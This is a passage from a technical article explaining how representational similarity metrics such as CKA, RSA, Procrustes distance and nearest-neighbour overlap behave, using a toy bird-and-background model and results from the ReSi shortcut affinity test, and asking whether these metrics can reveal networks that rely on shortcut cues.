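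- Object-only against cue-only: the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0. CKA is 0.
- Object-only against mixed: the products are 5, −3, −3 and 5, which add up to 4, or 16 over all four rows. CKA is $16 / (4 \times 4\sqrt{17}) = 1/\sqrt{17}$, about 0.24.
- Cue-only against mixed: the products are 5, 3, 3 and 5, which add up to 16, or 64 over all four rows. CKA is $64 / (4 \times 4\sqrt{17}) = 4/\sqrt{17}$, about 0.97.

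The mixed network therefore appears almost identical to a network that encodes nothing about birds, and quite different from one that encodes birds just as reliably.

### Why large directions dominate the score

For any two toy networks, $(a \cdot o,\ b \cdot c)$ and $(a' \cdot o,\ b' \cdot c)$, the same calculation gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a^2 a'^2 + b^2 b'^2}{\sqrt{a^4 + b^4}\ \sqrt{a'^4 + b'^4}}.$$

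The formula uses the squares of the strengths, which are variances. Doubling the background's strength quadruples its variance, so the mixed network is four times as similar to the cue-only network as to the object-only one. Tripling the strength, to $(o, 3c)$, raises CKA with the cue-only network to 0.99. The formula also treats $o$ and $c$ alike, so it cannot show whether the dominant value is the bird or the background.

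Kornblith and colleagues derive a general version. They break each representation down into perpendicular directions, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along direction $i$ (up to a constant) and $u_i$ the pattern of the images' positions along it. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \left(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y\right)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

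Each match between two directions counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so the few directions with the largest variance can determine almost the whole score. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and found that the networks shared mainly the directions with the largest variance. The final hidden layer had 64 neurons, but the shared part had only about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes.

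They defend this weighting by arguing that networks trained from different initializations develop similar high-variance directions, and that the distances between images, which depend mainly on those directions, have proved useful in other tasks. Training is also sensitive to scale. In simple linear models, it fits the highest-variance directions first.

However, a direction's variance does not determine how much it affects the predictions, because the readout can give a small activation a large weight. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ding and colleagues removed directions from a network's representation and compared the result with the original. CKA was still high after accuracy had fallen by over 15%. If the background dominates two representations, CKA can be high even when the networks encode birds quite differently. And if both networks encode a watermark that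 shifts their activations only slightly, it will hardly raise the score, even if it determines the label in both.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes compares the two representations directly, after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The score is the distance that remains:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*},$$

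where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes). A lower score means greater similarity, and 0 means that a rotation or reflection makes the two representations identical. If one network has fewer neurons, researchers can add columns of zeros to its matrix.

Rotations don't change the distance the formula gives, but shifts and scaling do, so researchers often centre both matrices and rescale them to a size of 1 first. Without rescaling, the object-only network is at a distance of 2.83 from the cue-only network but 4 from the mixed one, only because the mixed network has larger activations. After rescaling, the mixed network is 1.05 from the object-only network and 0.46 from the cue-only one, closer to both than they are to each other. Those two are 1.41 apart, which is the maximum possible distance.

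Large directions still count for more in Procrustes, but less so than in CKA. The term that measures the fit between the rescaled matrices, $\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*$, is 0.45 for the object-only and mixed networks and 0.89 for the cue-only and mixed networks. The second value is about twice the first, while with CKA the ratio is four to one. This may help explain why Procrustes generally followed changes in the networks' accuracy more closely than CKA in the experiments by Ding and colleagues. Procrustes is also a metric in the mathematical sense, so the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances from a third. CKA scores don't guarantee this.

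### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The last of the four metrics asks only which images lie closest together. For each image $i$, one finds the $k$ nearest other images in each network, $\mathcal{N}_X(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_Y(i)$, and calculates the Jaccard overlap of the two sets. The score is the average over all $N$ images:

$$J(X, Y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_X(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_Y(i)|}{|\mathcal{N}_X(i) \cup \mathcal{N}_Y(i)|}.$$

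If two networks agree on five of an image's ten nearest neighbours, their two lists contain 15 different neighbours, and the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Scores can therefore look low even when agreement is far above chance. With 10,000 images, two random lists of ten neighbours would share a neighbour in about 1% of cases.

In the toy model with $k = 1$, the object-only network pairs each image with the other image of the same type of bird, while the cue-only and mixed networks pair it with the other image on the same background. The mixed network's overlap is therefore 1 with the cue-only network and 0 with the object-only one. These overlaps would be the same if the mixed network's representation were $(o, 1.1c)$, because the cue only has to be slightly stronger than the object to determine the nearest neighbour.

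Researchers usually find nearest neighbours by the angle between activations, so rotating or scaling the activations doesn't change the score, but shifting them can. The score also doesn't depend on how more distant images are arranged, so two networks could form the same small clusters of similar photographs, place those clusters quite differently, and still score close to 1. A larger $k$ makes the comparison less local. *RL's Razor* describes a hybrid that applies CKA only to pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks.

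### Canonical correlation and linear regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is another common family of metrics. It finds a weighted combination of the neurons in each network so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further combinations, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change the score, so the variance along a direction no longer matters. In the toy model, the mixed network scores 1 against both the object-only and the cue-only networks because it contains all the information in each. CCA also gives a score of 1 to the pair $(2o, c)$ and $(o, 2c)$, which encode the same two values, while linear CKA gives that pair only 0.47.

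Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity metric that ignores invertible linear maps is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images. Such a map can then turn almost any arrangement of the images into any other, so the metric gives all these representations the same score. There is still a good argument for ignoring these maps, since the next layer could undo them without changing the network's answers.

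They also tested the metrics on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. This result strongly supported using CKA, but its advantage was far smaller for transformers. Klabunde and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that no measure consistently did best across layer-matching tests.

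Linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's and reports the share of the variance that it explains. The score depends on which network is used to predict the other. The mixed network predicts the object-only network perfectly, but the object-only network explains only 20% of the variance in the mixed one, and the cue-only network explains the other 80%. The score doesn't change when any invertible linear map is applied to the predicting network's activations, but the predicted network's activations can only be rotated, scaled or shifted without changing it.

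These are the toy model's results for all six methods, with Procrustes after centring and rescaling:

| Method | Changes that leave the score the same | Object-only and cue-only | Object-only and mixed | Cue-only and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (distances, rank correlation) | Rotation, scaling, shift | −0.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, scaling, shift | 0 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | Rotation, scaling, shift | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.46 |
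| Jaccard overlap (angles, $k = 1$) | Rotation, scaling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | Any invertible linear map, shift | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression (first network predicts second) | Rotation, scaling, shift | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

### Layer, pooling and centring

The score also depends on which layers' activations are compared. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that comparing every layer with every other gives the most detail but takes the most computation, and that many studies use only the final hidden layer. That layer is a natural choice for studying shortcuts because it is the readout's only input.

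In early layers, networks can look alike simply because images with similar pixels produce similar activations. Cui and colleagues showed this with the first layer of several ResNet-18s. They made two networks useless by adding random noise to every weight, yet linear CKA between them was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between a network pretrained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. They then used regression to remove the part of each network's similarity matrix that could be explained by similarity between the input images. CKA fell to 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. They used only 20 images, which may also have raised the original scores.

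A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each image, with many channels at every position, so researchers have to turn the grid into rows and columns. They can treat every channel at every position as a separate neuron, but then the metric ignores which positions were next to each other. They can give each position its own row, which requires the two networks' grids to have the same height and width. Or they can average each channel over the whole image, which keeps the matrix small but can discard information about location. Averaging would be a poor choice for studying a shortcut such as Suhail and Sethi's white squares, whose position alone predicted the label. For transformers, researchers face a similar choice between averaging all the tokens and using only the token passed to the classifier.

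Centring can change the result completely. Suppose the object-only network's activations are $o + 10$ instead of $o$, and the cue-only network's are $c + 10$ instead of $c$. The added constant contains no information about the images, but without centring it raises the CKA between the two networks from 0 to 0.98. This matters in practice because ReLU activations are never negative, so their averages are usually above zero.

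### The number of images and outliers

With too few images, CKA is too high. If two representations were unrelated random noise, each with $D$ independent neurons of equal variance, linear CKA on $N$ images would be about

$$\frac{D}{N + D}$$

instead of 0. For 2,048 neurons, that is 0.67 with 1,000 images, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.02 with 100,000. Real layers are less affected, since a few directions usually hold most of the variance. The survey recommends a corrected ("debiased") estimator, especially when there are fewer images than neurons. It also describes a similar effect for a close relative of Procrustes. Two networks appeared less alike as the number of images grew relative to the number of neurons, until the score settled.

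Researchers can increase the number of images until the scores stop changing. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) did this with ImageNet and found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, ten from each class. A version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a function that emphasises very close neighbours needed 30,000 images to become stable. The paper attributes the difference to fine details of particular images, which affect local comparisons more.

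CKA is also sensitive to outliers. Klabunde and colleagues report that Davari and colleagues brought the CKA between two identical representations almost to zero by moving a single image in one of them, while the classes remained just as easy to separate. The toy model shows a similar effect with two identical object-only networks and 1,000 images, half of them waterbirds. If one waterbird is moved further out in the waterbird direction in one network, both networks still classify every image correctly, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.56 when that image is 30 times as far out as the others, and to 0.11 when it is 100 times as far. Metrics based on ranks or neighbours are much less affected, because the move changes only the 999 distances that involve this image, out of 499,500.

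### How researchers regard the metrics now

CKA remains a common choice. *MIPIC* (2026) still presents it as a more robust and efficient alternative to CCA, but the surveys are more cautious. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and concluded that no measure generally stands out, and that different measures can give substantially different results for the same two models. They recommend choosing a measure based on its invariances and how well it has performed in tests that resemble the intended use, and also comparing the models' outputs.

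They also warn that scores between the extremes are hard to interpret. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, though it sounds close to perfect. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) make the broader point in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, their review of work on brains, minds and machines, that comparing similarities between items does not establish whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

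The uncertainty arises partly because models can differ in many ways, such as accuracy, robustness or preference for texture over shape, so a similarity score has no single correct answer to match. Klabunde and colleagues therefore test metrics against more specific standards in the *ReSi* benchmark. Some tests check whether the scores follow differences in the models' predictions. Others, including the shortcut affinity test, check whether models trained the same way score as more similar than models trained differently.

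## Can similarity metrics tell models that use a shortcut from models that do not?

Several metrics can separate models that use a shortcut from models that do not, at least when the networks share an architecture and researchers already know how to group them. The main evidence is the shortcut affinity test in the *ReSi* benchmark, where CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard overlap separated groups of convolutional networks perfectly but did less well on a large vision transformer and on some language models. Even perfect separation shows only that the groups have different representations, not which group uses a shortcut or that a shortcut caused the difference.

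### How the benchmark judges a metric

To judge a metric, researchers need networks whose true similarity they already know. Klabunde and colleagues approach this in two ways. In "grounding by prediction", they train ten networks that differ only in their random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They then check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or output. In "grounding by design", which the shortcut affinity test uses, they train groups of networks under different conditions and expect each network to resemble members of its own group more than members of other groups.

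The whole benchmark has six tests, which cover 24 metrics, 14 architectures and seven datasets. The datasets contain images, text and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

### Coloured dots as a shortcut

For images, Klabunde and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of much smaller photographs. They gave every class its own colour and put a small dot at a random position in each training image. They then trained networks on five versions of each dataset, in which the dot had the correct class's colour in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images and a random colour in the rest. The dot therefore gave no information about the class at 0%, while at 100% a network could classify every training image by the dot alone.

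They trained five networks with different seeds at each level for each of seven architectures. Three of the architectures were ResNets, two were VGGs (an older family of convolutional networks) and two were vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/32. The convolutional networks started from random weights, and the transformers from weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

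The researchers checked whether the networks had learned the shortcut by measuring their accuracy on images with randomly coloured dots, where a network that relies on the colours does worse. The networks trained at 25% and 50% did not form clearly separate groups, so the researchers dropped them. That left three groups of five networks (0%, 75% and 100%) for each architecture and dataset.

The shortcut reduced accuracy far more on CIFAR-100, where accuracies ranged from roughly 10% to 80%, than on ImageNet-100, where they ranged from about 60% to 80%. The size of the dot may explain the difference. A dot five pixels wide covers about 2% of a CIFAR-100 image but 0.04% of an ImageNet-100 image, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on larger cues. Because the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-100 was still about 60%, even the networks trained there with perfectly reliable dots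 had learned a good deal about the objects.

Klabunde and colleagues then ran all 15 networks on the same test images, again using random dots to break the link between colour and class. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer and computed every metric for every pair of networks. They chose this layer because the predictions come directly from it, so the accuracy check also applies to its representation. The accuracy check would not show whether an earlier layer had learned the shortcut.

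### How the test turns similarities into a score

The conformity rate, the simpler of the test's two scores, is the share of comparisons that a metric passes. Each comparison pairs a network with another from its own group and with one from a different group. The metric passes if it gives the same-group pair at least as high a similarity as the mixed pair. With three groups of five networks, there are 15 × 4 × 10 = 600 comparisons. A metric that assigned similarities at random would pass about half of them.

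The main score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), treats the metric as a detector of pairs from the same group. At each point in a list of all pairs, ranked from most to least similar, precision is the share of pairs so far that come from the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs found so far. The AUPRC is, in effect, the average precision at the points where a same-group pair appears.

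For example, suppose networks A1 and A2 use a shortcut, B1 and B2 do not, and a metric ranks the pairs like this:

| Rank | Pair | Same group? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 and A2 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A1 and B1 | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | B1 and B2 | Yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 4 to 6 | The other mixed pairs | No | Falls to 2/6 | 2/2 |

Precision is 1 at the first same-group pair and 0.67 at the second, which averages to an AUPRC of 0.83. The AUPRC would be 1 only if every same-group pair ranked above every mixed pair. The metric passes seven of the eight conformity comparisons and fails the other because it rates B1 as more similar to A1 than to B2.

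A random ranking scores roughly the share of same-group pairs in the list, which is probably about 0.17 here. Three groups of five networks give 105 pairs, 30 of them within the same group. If the list included each pair once, the chance level would be about 0.29 and the worst possible ranking would score 0.16, but some published scores are as low as 0.15. The scores do fit a list that includes every mixed pair twice, once for each of its two groups, so that same-group pairs make up 30 of 180 entries.

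With that count, a metric that detects only two of the three groups can still score quite well. Its AUPRC is about 0.72 if it ranks all pairs from those two groups first and all pairs from the remaining group last.

### Results for vision models

These are the AUPRC scores on ImageNet-100 for the four metrics explained most fully above and three others:

| Metric | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet101 | VGG11 | VGG19 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 |
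|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| SVCCA | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
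| Magnitude difference | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

And these are the scores on CIFAR-100, where numerical problems left two gaps:

| Metric | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet101 | VGG11 | VGG19 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
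| Jaccard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| SVCCA | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Magnitude difference | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard scored 1.00 for all five convolutional architectures on both datasets. A score of 1.00 requires separating the 75% group from both the 0% and 100% groups, so these metrics were sensitive to how reliable the shortcut had been in training. On ImageNet-100, they separated the groups even though the groups' accuracies were fairly close.

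SVCCA, a form of CCA that first keeps only the highest-variance directions, enough to explain 99% of the variance, did much worse. CCA ignores how strongly a network encodes a property. If all three groups encoded both the dots and the objects and differed mainly in how strongly, SVCCA would miss most of the difference between them. Another version of CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that matter most to the representation, scored 0.99 for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, which fits this explanation. It was less consistent elsewhere, scoring 0.65 for ResNet101.

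Magnitude difference is much cruder than the other metrics. It averages a network's activations over all the images, measures the length of the resulting vector, and compares that single number between networks. Its low scores on ImageNet-100 are therefore unsurprising.

ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100 was the hardest case, and none of the 24 metrics scored above 0.79. These networks may have varied so much from seed to seed within each shortcut group that the groups were harder to separate. In the benchmark's accuracy test, which uses ten networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, CKA's rank correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.90 for ViT-L/32, compared with −0.20 to 0.40 for the other six architectures. Changing the seed alone therefore seems to have produced ViT-L/32 networks that differed substantially in both accuracy and representation.

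### Results for language models and graphs

The metrics were less successful on text. Klabunde and colleagues used SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and planted the shortcut by putting a special token before each sentence. With only two classes, a token that never matched the label would still reveal it, so the weakest shortcut had to match about as often as a random guess would. The groups in the final test had matching rates of 55.8%, 88.9% and 100%.

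For BERT, a widely used language model, the groups' accuracies were clearly separate, but CKA's AUPRC was only 0.38. Procrustes scored 0.43 and RSA 0.47. Jaccard tied with two other neighbour-based metrics for the highest score, 0.64. These scores come from the activations of the one token that BERT passes to its classifier. When the researchers averaged the activations of all tokens instead, CKA's AUPRC fell to 0.27.

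The starting points of the networks probably explain much of this. Klabunde and colleagues began from BERT models that other researchers had pretrained with different seeds, because further training changes BERT rather little and they wanted the test to be challenging. Networks in the same group therefore had different histories before they met the shortcut. For ALBERT and SmolLM2, two other language models, every network started from the same pretrained weights, and CKA scored higher on both text datasets:

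| Model | Starting weights | SST2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Different for each seed | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| ALBERT | The same | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| SmolLM2 | The same | 0.87 | 0.94 |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The three models differ in other ways, including size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Still, it suggests that variation unrelated to a shortcut can hide differences in how models use it, even within one architecture.

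The results for graphs also depended on the model. On a dataset from Flickr, CKA scored 1.00 for GraphSAGE, a network that Klabunde and colleagues describe as very sensitive to shortcuts. It scored only 0.28 for GCN and 0.33 for GAT, which were more robust. Jaccard scored 1.00 for GCN, so the groups' representations were distinguishable, but CKA did not detect the difference.

### Later metrics tested on ReSi

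Other researchers can run new metrics on the benchmark's networks. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, did so with versions of CKA based on diffusion, a way of describing a dataset by imagining a random walk between its items. They start from CKA's centred similarity matrix $K$ for $N$ images and turn it into a table of probabilities:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha K.$$

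The first term gives every image the same probability, $1/N$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that keeps the entries from becoming negative. Each row of $P$ sums to 1, so $P_{ij}$ can serve as the probability of stepping from image $i$ to image $j$. A step is more likely between images that the network represents as similar.

Comparing two networks by $P$ gives the same result as ordinary CKA, because centring removes the first term and CKA ignores scaling. The "multi-scale" version uses a power of $P$, such as $P^2$, which describes walks of two steps. Since the rows and columns of $K$ add up to zero,

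$$P^2 = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha^2 K^2.$$

The two-step comparison is therefore ordinary CKA with $K^2$ in place of $K$. This squares the variance along each direction, so high-variance directions dominate the score even more. In the toy model, the mixed network's similarity to the cue-only network rises from 0.97 to 0.998, while its similarity to the object-only network falls from 0.24 to 0.06. The final multi-scale score is a weighted average of the ordinary and two-step results, with twice as much weight on the ordinary result.

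Their other method, alternating diffusion, multiplies the probability tables of several layers to get one table for the whole network. This lets the method compare networks using more than the last hidden layer.

These are the AUPRC scores in the shortcut affinity test. Gaussian CKA, which gives more weight to close neighbours, does not use diffusion:

| Metric | ResNet18 on ImageNet-100 | BERT on SST2 |
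|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-scale linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alternating-diffusion linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.99 |

On ResNet18 there was no room for improvement, and combining several layers made the result slightly worse. Khandaita and Gerken do not explain the jump from 0.38 to 1.00 on BERT, and diffusion is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Gaussian CKA reached 1.00 without it. Multi-scale CKA also consists largely of ordinary CKA, and the two had almost the same score for BERT (0.61 and 0.59) in the benchmark's test with randomised labels.

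All seven metrics that Khandaita and Gerken added to the comparison scored at least 0.96 on BERT, while none of the original 24 scored above 0.64. The researchers used the benchmark's released code and models, but the gap could still arise if their calculations grouped the networks or prepared the text differently from the original ones. Recomputing ordinary CKA alongside the new metrics would show whether this happened. Until someone does that, the BERT result is weak evidence that diffusion helps to detect shortcuts. The paper's main claims concern other tests, which measure how well the metrics follow differences in accuracy and output.

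### What a high score means

AUPRC depends only on the order of the similarities. CKA would get an AUPRC of 1.00 whether same-group pairs scored 0.95 and mixed pairs 0.94, or same-group pairs scored 0.9 and mixed pairs 0.1. The test therefore doesn't provide a threshold above which two networks can be said to share a shortcut. Someone who measures a CKA of 0.9 between two networks cannot interpret it without reference groups.

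A perfect score does not identify which group uses the shortcut either, because a pair of networks counts as same-group whether both rely on the dots or both ignore them. As in the toy model, CKA treats the object and the cue alike, so swapping them would leave the scores unchanged.

A metric can also score perfectly without responding to the shortcut itself. The clearest example is magnitude difference, which scored 0.99 for ResNet18 and 1.00 for VGG11 on CIFAR-100, although it reduces each network to a single number and ignores which images the network treats as similar. Training with reliable dots evidently changed the overall size of the activations, and this side effect was enough to separate the networks.

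Other changes in training also produce groups that the metrics can separate. The benchmark contains a test in which networks learned from labels with different amounts of random error, and another in which they learned from images with different amounts of added noise. These are the AUPRC scores for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100:

| What differed in training | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
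| Reliability of the dots | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of randomised labels | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Amount of noise in the images | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

A researcher who had only the CKA scores from one of these experiments would see that the networks fell into groups, but could not tell whether dots, labels or noise had caused the grouping. The result would justify further tests, such as changing suspected cues and measuring the effect on each group's predictions.

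The groups also differ in accuracy, because Klabunde and colleagues selected them for that. When the dots are random, a network that relies on them clusters images of the same class less well in its representation. A metric could therefore separate the groups by how well each network clusters the true classes, without being sensitive to the dots in any other way. One could also sort these networks fairly well by accuracy alone. A harder test would use networks that have equal accuracy but rely on different cues.

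The results also don't show whether a metric can distinguish two networks that share a shortcut from two that rely on different shortcuts, which matters for finding shared weaknesses. Klabunde and colleagues assigned the colours to the classes once and used the same assignment throughout, so every network that learned the shortcut learned the same link between colour and class. No group relied on a different planted cue, such as a symbol or the position of a square.

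Planted dots are also easier to control than natural cues. The researchers could make them perfectly reliable and randomise them in the test images without changing anything else. A background or texture is harder to remove cleanly and may be partly a genuine feature. The metrics' sensitivity to dots may not carry over to such cues.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what the networks learn, and that two networks with identical behaviour could still have different representations. They also examined only the last hidden layer in this test. As in their survey, no metric was best everywhere. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language but eighth for vision and 11th for graphs, while Jaccard was the best overall for vision.

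### How architecture can hide a shared shortcut

The shortcut affinity test compares only pairs of networks with the same architecture. Finding out whether a ResNet and a transformer share a shortcut requires comparing across architectures, where the metrics also respond to differences unrelated to the shortcut.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, examined how strongly metrics separate models by type. They compared 35 models trained on ImageNet, which they divided into six families:

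- convolutional networks trained with labels
- convolutional networks trained by self-supervision
- vision transformers trained with labels
- vision transformers trained by self-supervision
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers
- Swin, a transformer that focuses on local regions, as convolutional networks do

The researchers ran the models on a balanced set of ImageNet images and compared the activations of their penultimate layers. For each metric, they calculated the similarity of models within and between families, and measured the gap with a statistic called d-prime:

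$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\text{within}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{between}}^2\right)}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity and $\sigma^2$ its variance. A d-prime of 2 means that the two averages are two typical standard deviations apart, which researchers conventionally regard as strong separation. They also calculated ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families. Chance is 0.5.

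| Metric | d-prime | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.81 |

Soft matching pairs individual neurons but can divide each neuron's weight among several partners. Of the three methods that fit one representation to the other, those that allowed less freedom separated the model families more strongly. RSA, which does no fitting, separated them best. RSA and soft matching also reliably separated supervised from self-supervised models with the same kind of architecture.

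The families differ in size, which affects how far these averages generalise. Fourteen of the 35 models are convolutional networks trained with labels, so they supply 91 of the 125 same-family pairs. If the ROC-AUC counts each pair once, it depends heavily on how similar those networks are to each other. Wu and colleagues also point out that their standard rests on the intuition that models from the same family should be more similar. Models from different families may sometimes arrive at similar representations.

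Even so, the results suggest a serious problem for anyone looking for shared shortcuts. A version of the toy model makes it concrete. Suppose a convolutional network's activations also contain a pattern $g$ that comes from its architecture, and a transformer's contain a different pattern $h$. Both patterns take the values +1 and −1, and across the comparison images they are unrelated to each other, to the object $o$ and to the cue $c$. Suppose also that each network encodes its architectural pattern twice as strongly as the object or cue it relies on. Linear CKA then gives these scores:

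| First network | Second network | What they share | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, uses the cue: $(c, 2g)$ | Transformer, uses the cue: $(c, 2h)$ | The shortcut | 1/17 = 0.06 |
| Convolutional, uses the cue: $(c, 2g)$ | Convolutional, uses the object: $(o, 2g)$ | The architecture | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| Convolutional, uses the cue: $(c, 2g)$ | Transformer, uses the object: $(o, 2h)$ | Neither | 0 |

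The two networks that share a shortcut would both mislabel a landbird on water, yet their similarity score is close to zero. The two convolutional networks score as almost identical, even though only one of them would make that mistake. Sharing the shortcut does raise the score between architectures from 0 to 0.06, but this small rise is visible only when comparing pairs made up of the same two architectures.

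The strength of the architectural patterns in this example is invented, and in real networks it will depend on the models and the layer. But real models also appear to share shortcuts and still look different. All 35 models in Wu and colleagues' study learned from the same ImageNet training images, and most of the shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues detected in ImageNet carried over to a wide range of classifiers. Many of the 35 models therefore probably share some shortcuts, yet the metrics clearly separate their families.

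A metric that is less sensitive to architecture would not necessarily solve the problem. Linear regression separated the families least, so architecture might obscure less of what it measures. But it was also among the least dependable metrics for transformers in the shortcut affinity test. For ViT-B/32, its AUPRC was 0.57 on ImageNet-100 and 0.20, which is close to chance, on CIFAR-100.

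## How does the choice of comparison images change the score?

A similarity score measures how similarly two networks represent a particular set of images, and another set can give a very different score. If a cue and an object appear together in most of the comparison images, a network that encodes only the cue will look much like a network that encodes only the object. The shortcut affinity test avoided this problem by colouring the dots at random. Researchers who compare networks on ordinary photographs usually don't know which cues go with which labels.

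### Why correlated images make unrelated networks look alike

In the toy model, the object-only network represents image $i$ by its bird value $o_i$, and the cue-only network represents it by its background value $c_i$. Suppose there are $N$ comparison images, with both kinds of bird and both kinds of background equally common, so that each value averages zero. For images $i$ and $j$, the entries in the two similarity matrices are $o_i o_j$ and $c_i c_j$. The top line of linear CKA is then

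$$\sum_{i,j} o_i o_j\, c_i c_j = \left(\sum_i o_i c_i\right)^2.$$

Every entry in either matrix is +1 or −1, so each matrix has an overall size of $N$. Dividing by both sizes gives

$$\text{CKA} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i c_i\right)^2 = r^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between bird and background across the comparison images. If the two match in a share $m$ of the images, the product $o_i c_i$ is +1 in those images and −1 in the rest, so $r = 2m - 1$.

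| Images in which bird and background match | $r$ | CKA between object-only and cue-only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5% | −0.9 | 0.81 |

At 95%, the two networks score 0.81 even though they have no feature in common. In the last row, if each network's readout uses its one value in the obvious way, the two networks give different labels to 95% of the images. CKA is still the same as when they agree on 95%, because squaring the correlation discards its sign.

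With centring, CKA still equals the squared correlation when the classes are unequal in size. On the Waterbirds training images, the correlation $r$ is 0.87, so these two networks would score 0.75. On the test images, where the backgrounds are balanced, they would score 0.

Changing the metric doesn't help. With many images, 95% of them matched, RSA, CCA and linear regression also give about 0.81, and the Procrustes distance falls from 1.41 to 0.45. All these metrics depend only on where the networks place the images, and the two networks place 95% of them in corresponding positions.

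Networks that encode both values are affected too. For $(a \cdot o,\ b \cdot c)$ and $(a' \cdot o,\ b' \cdot c)$, the earlier formula becomes

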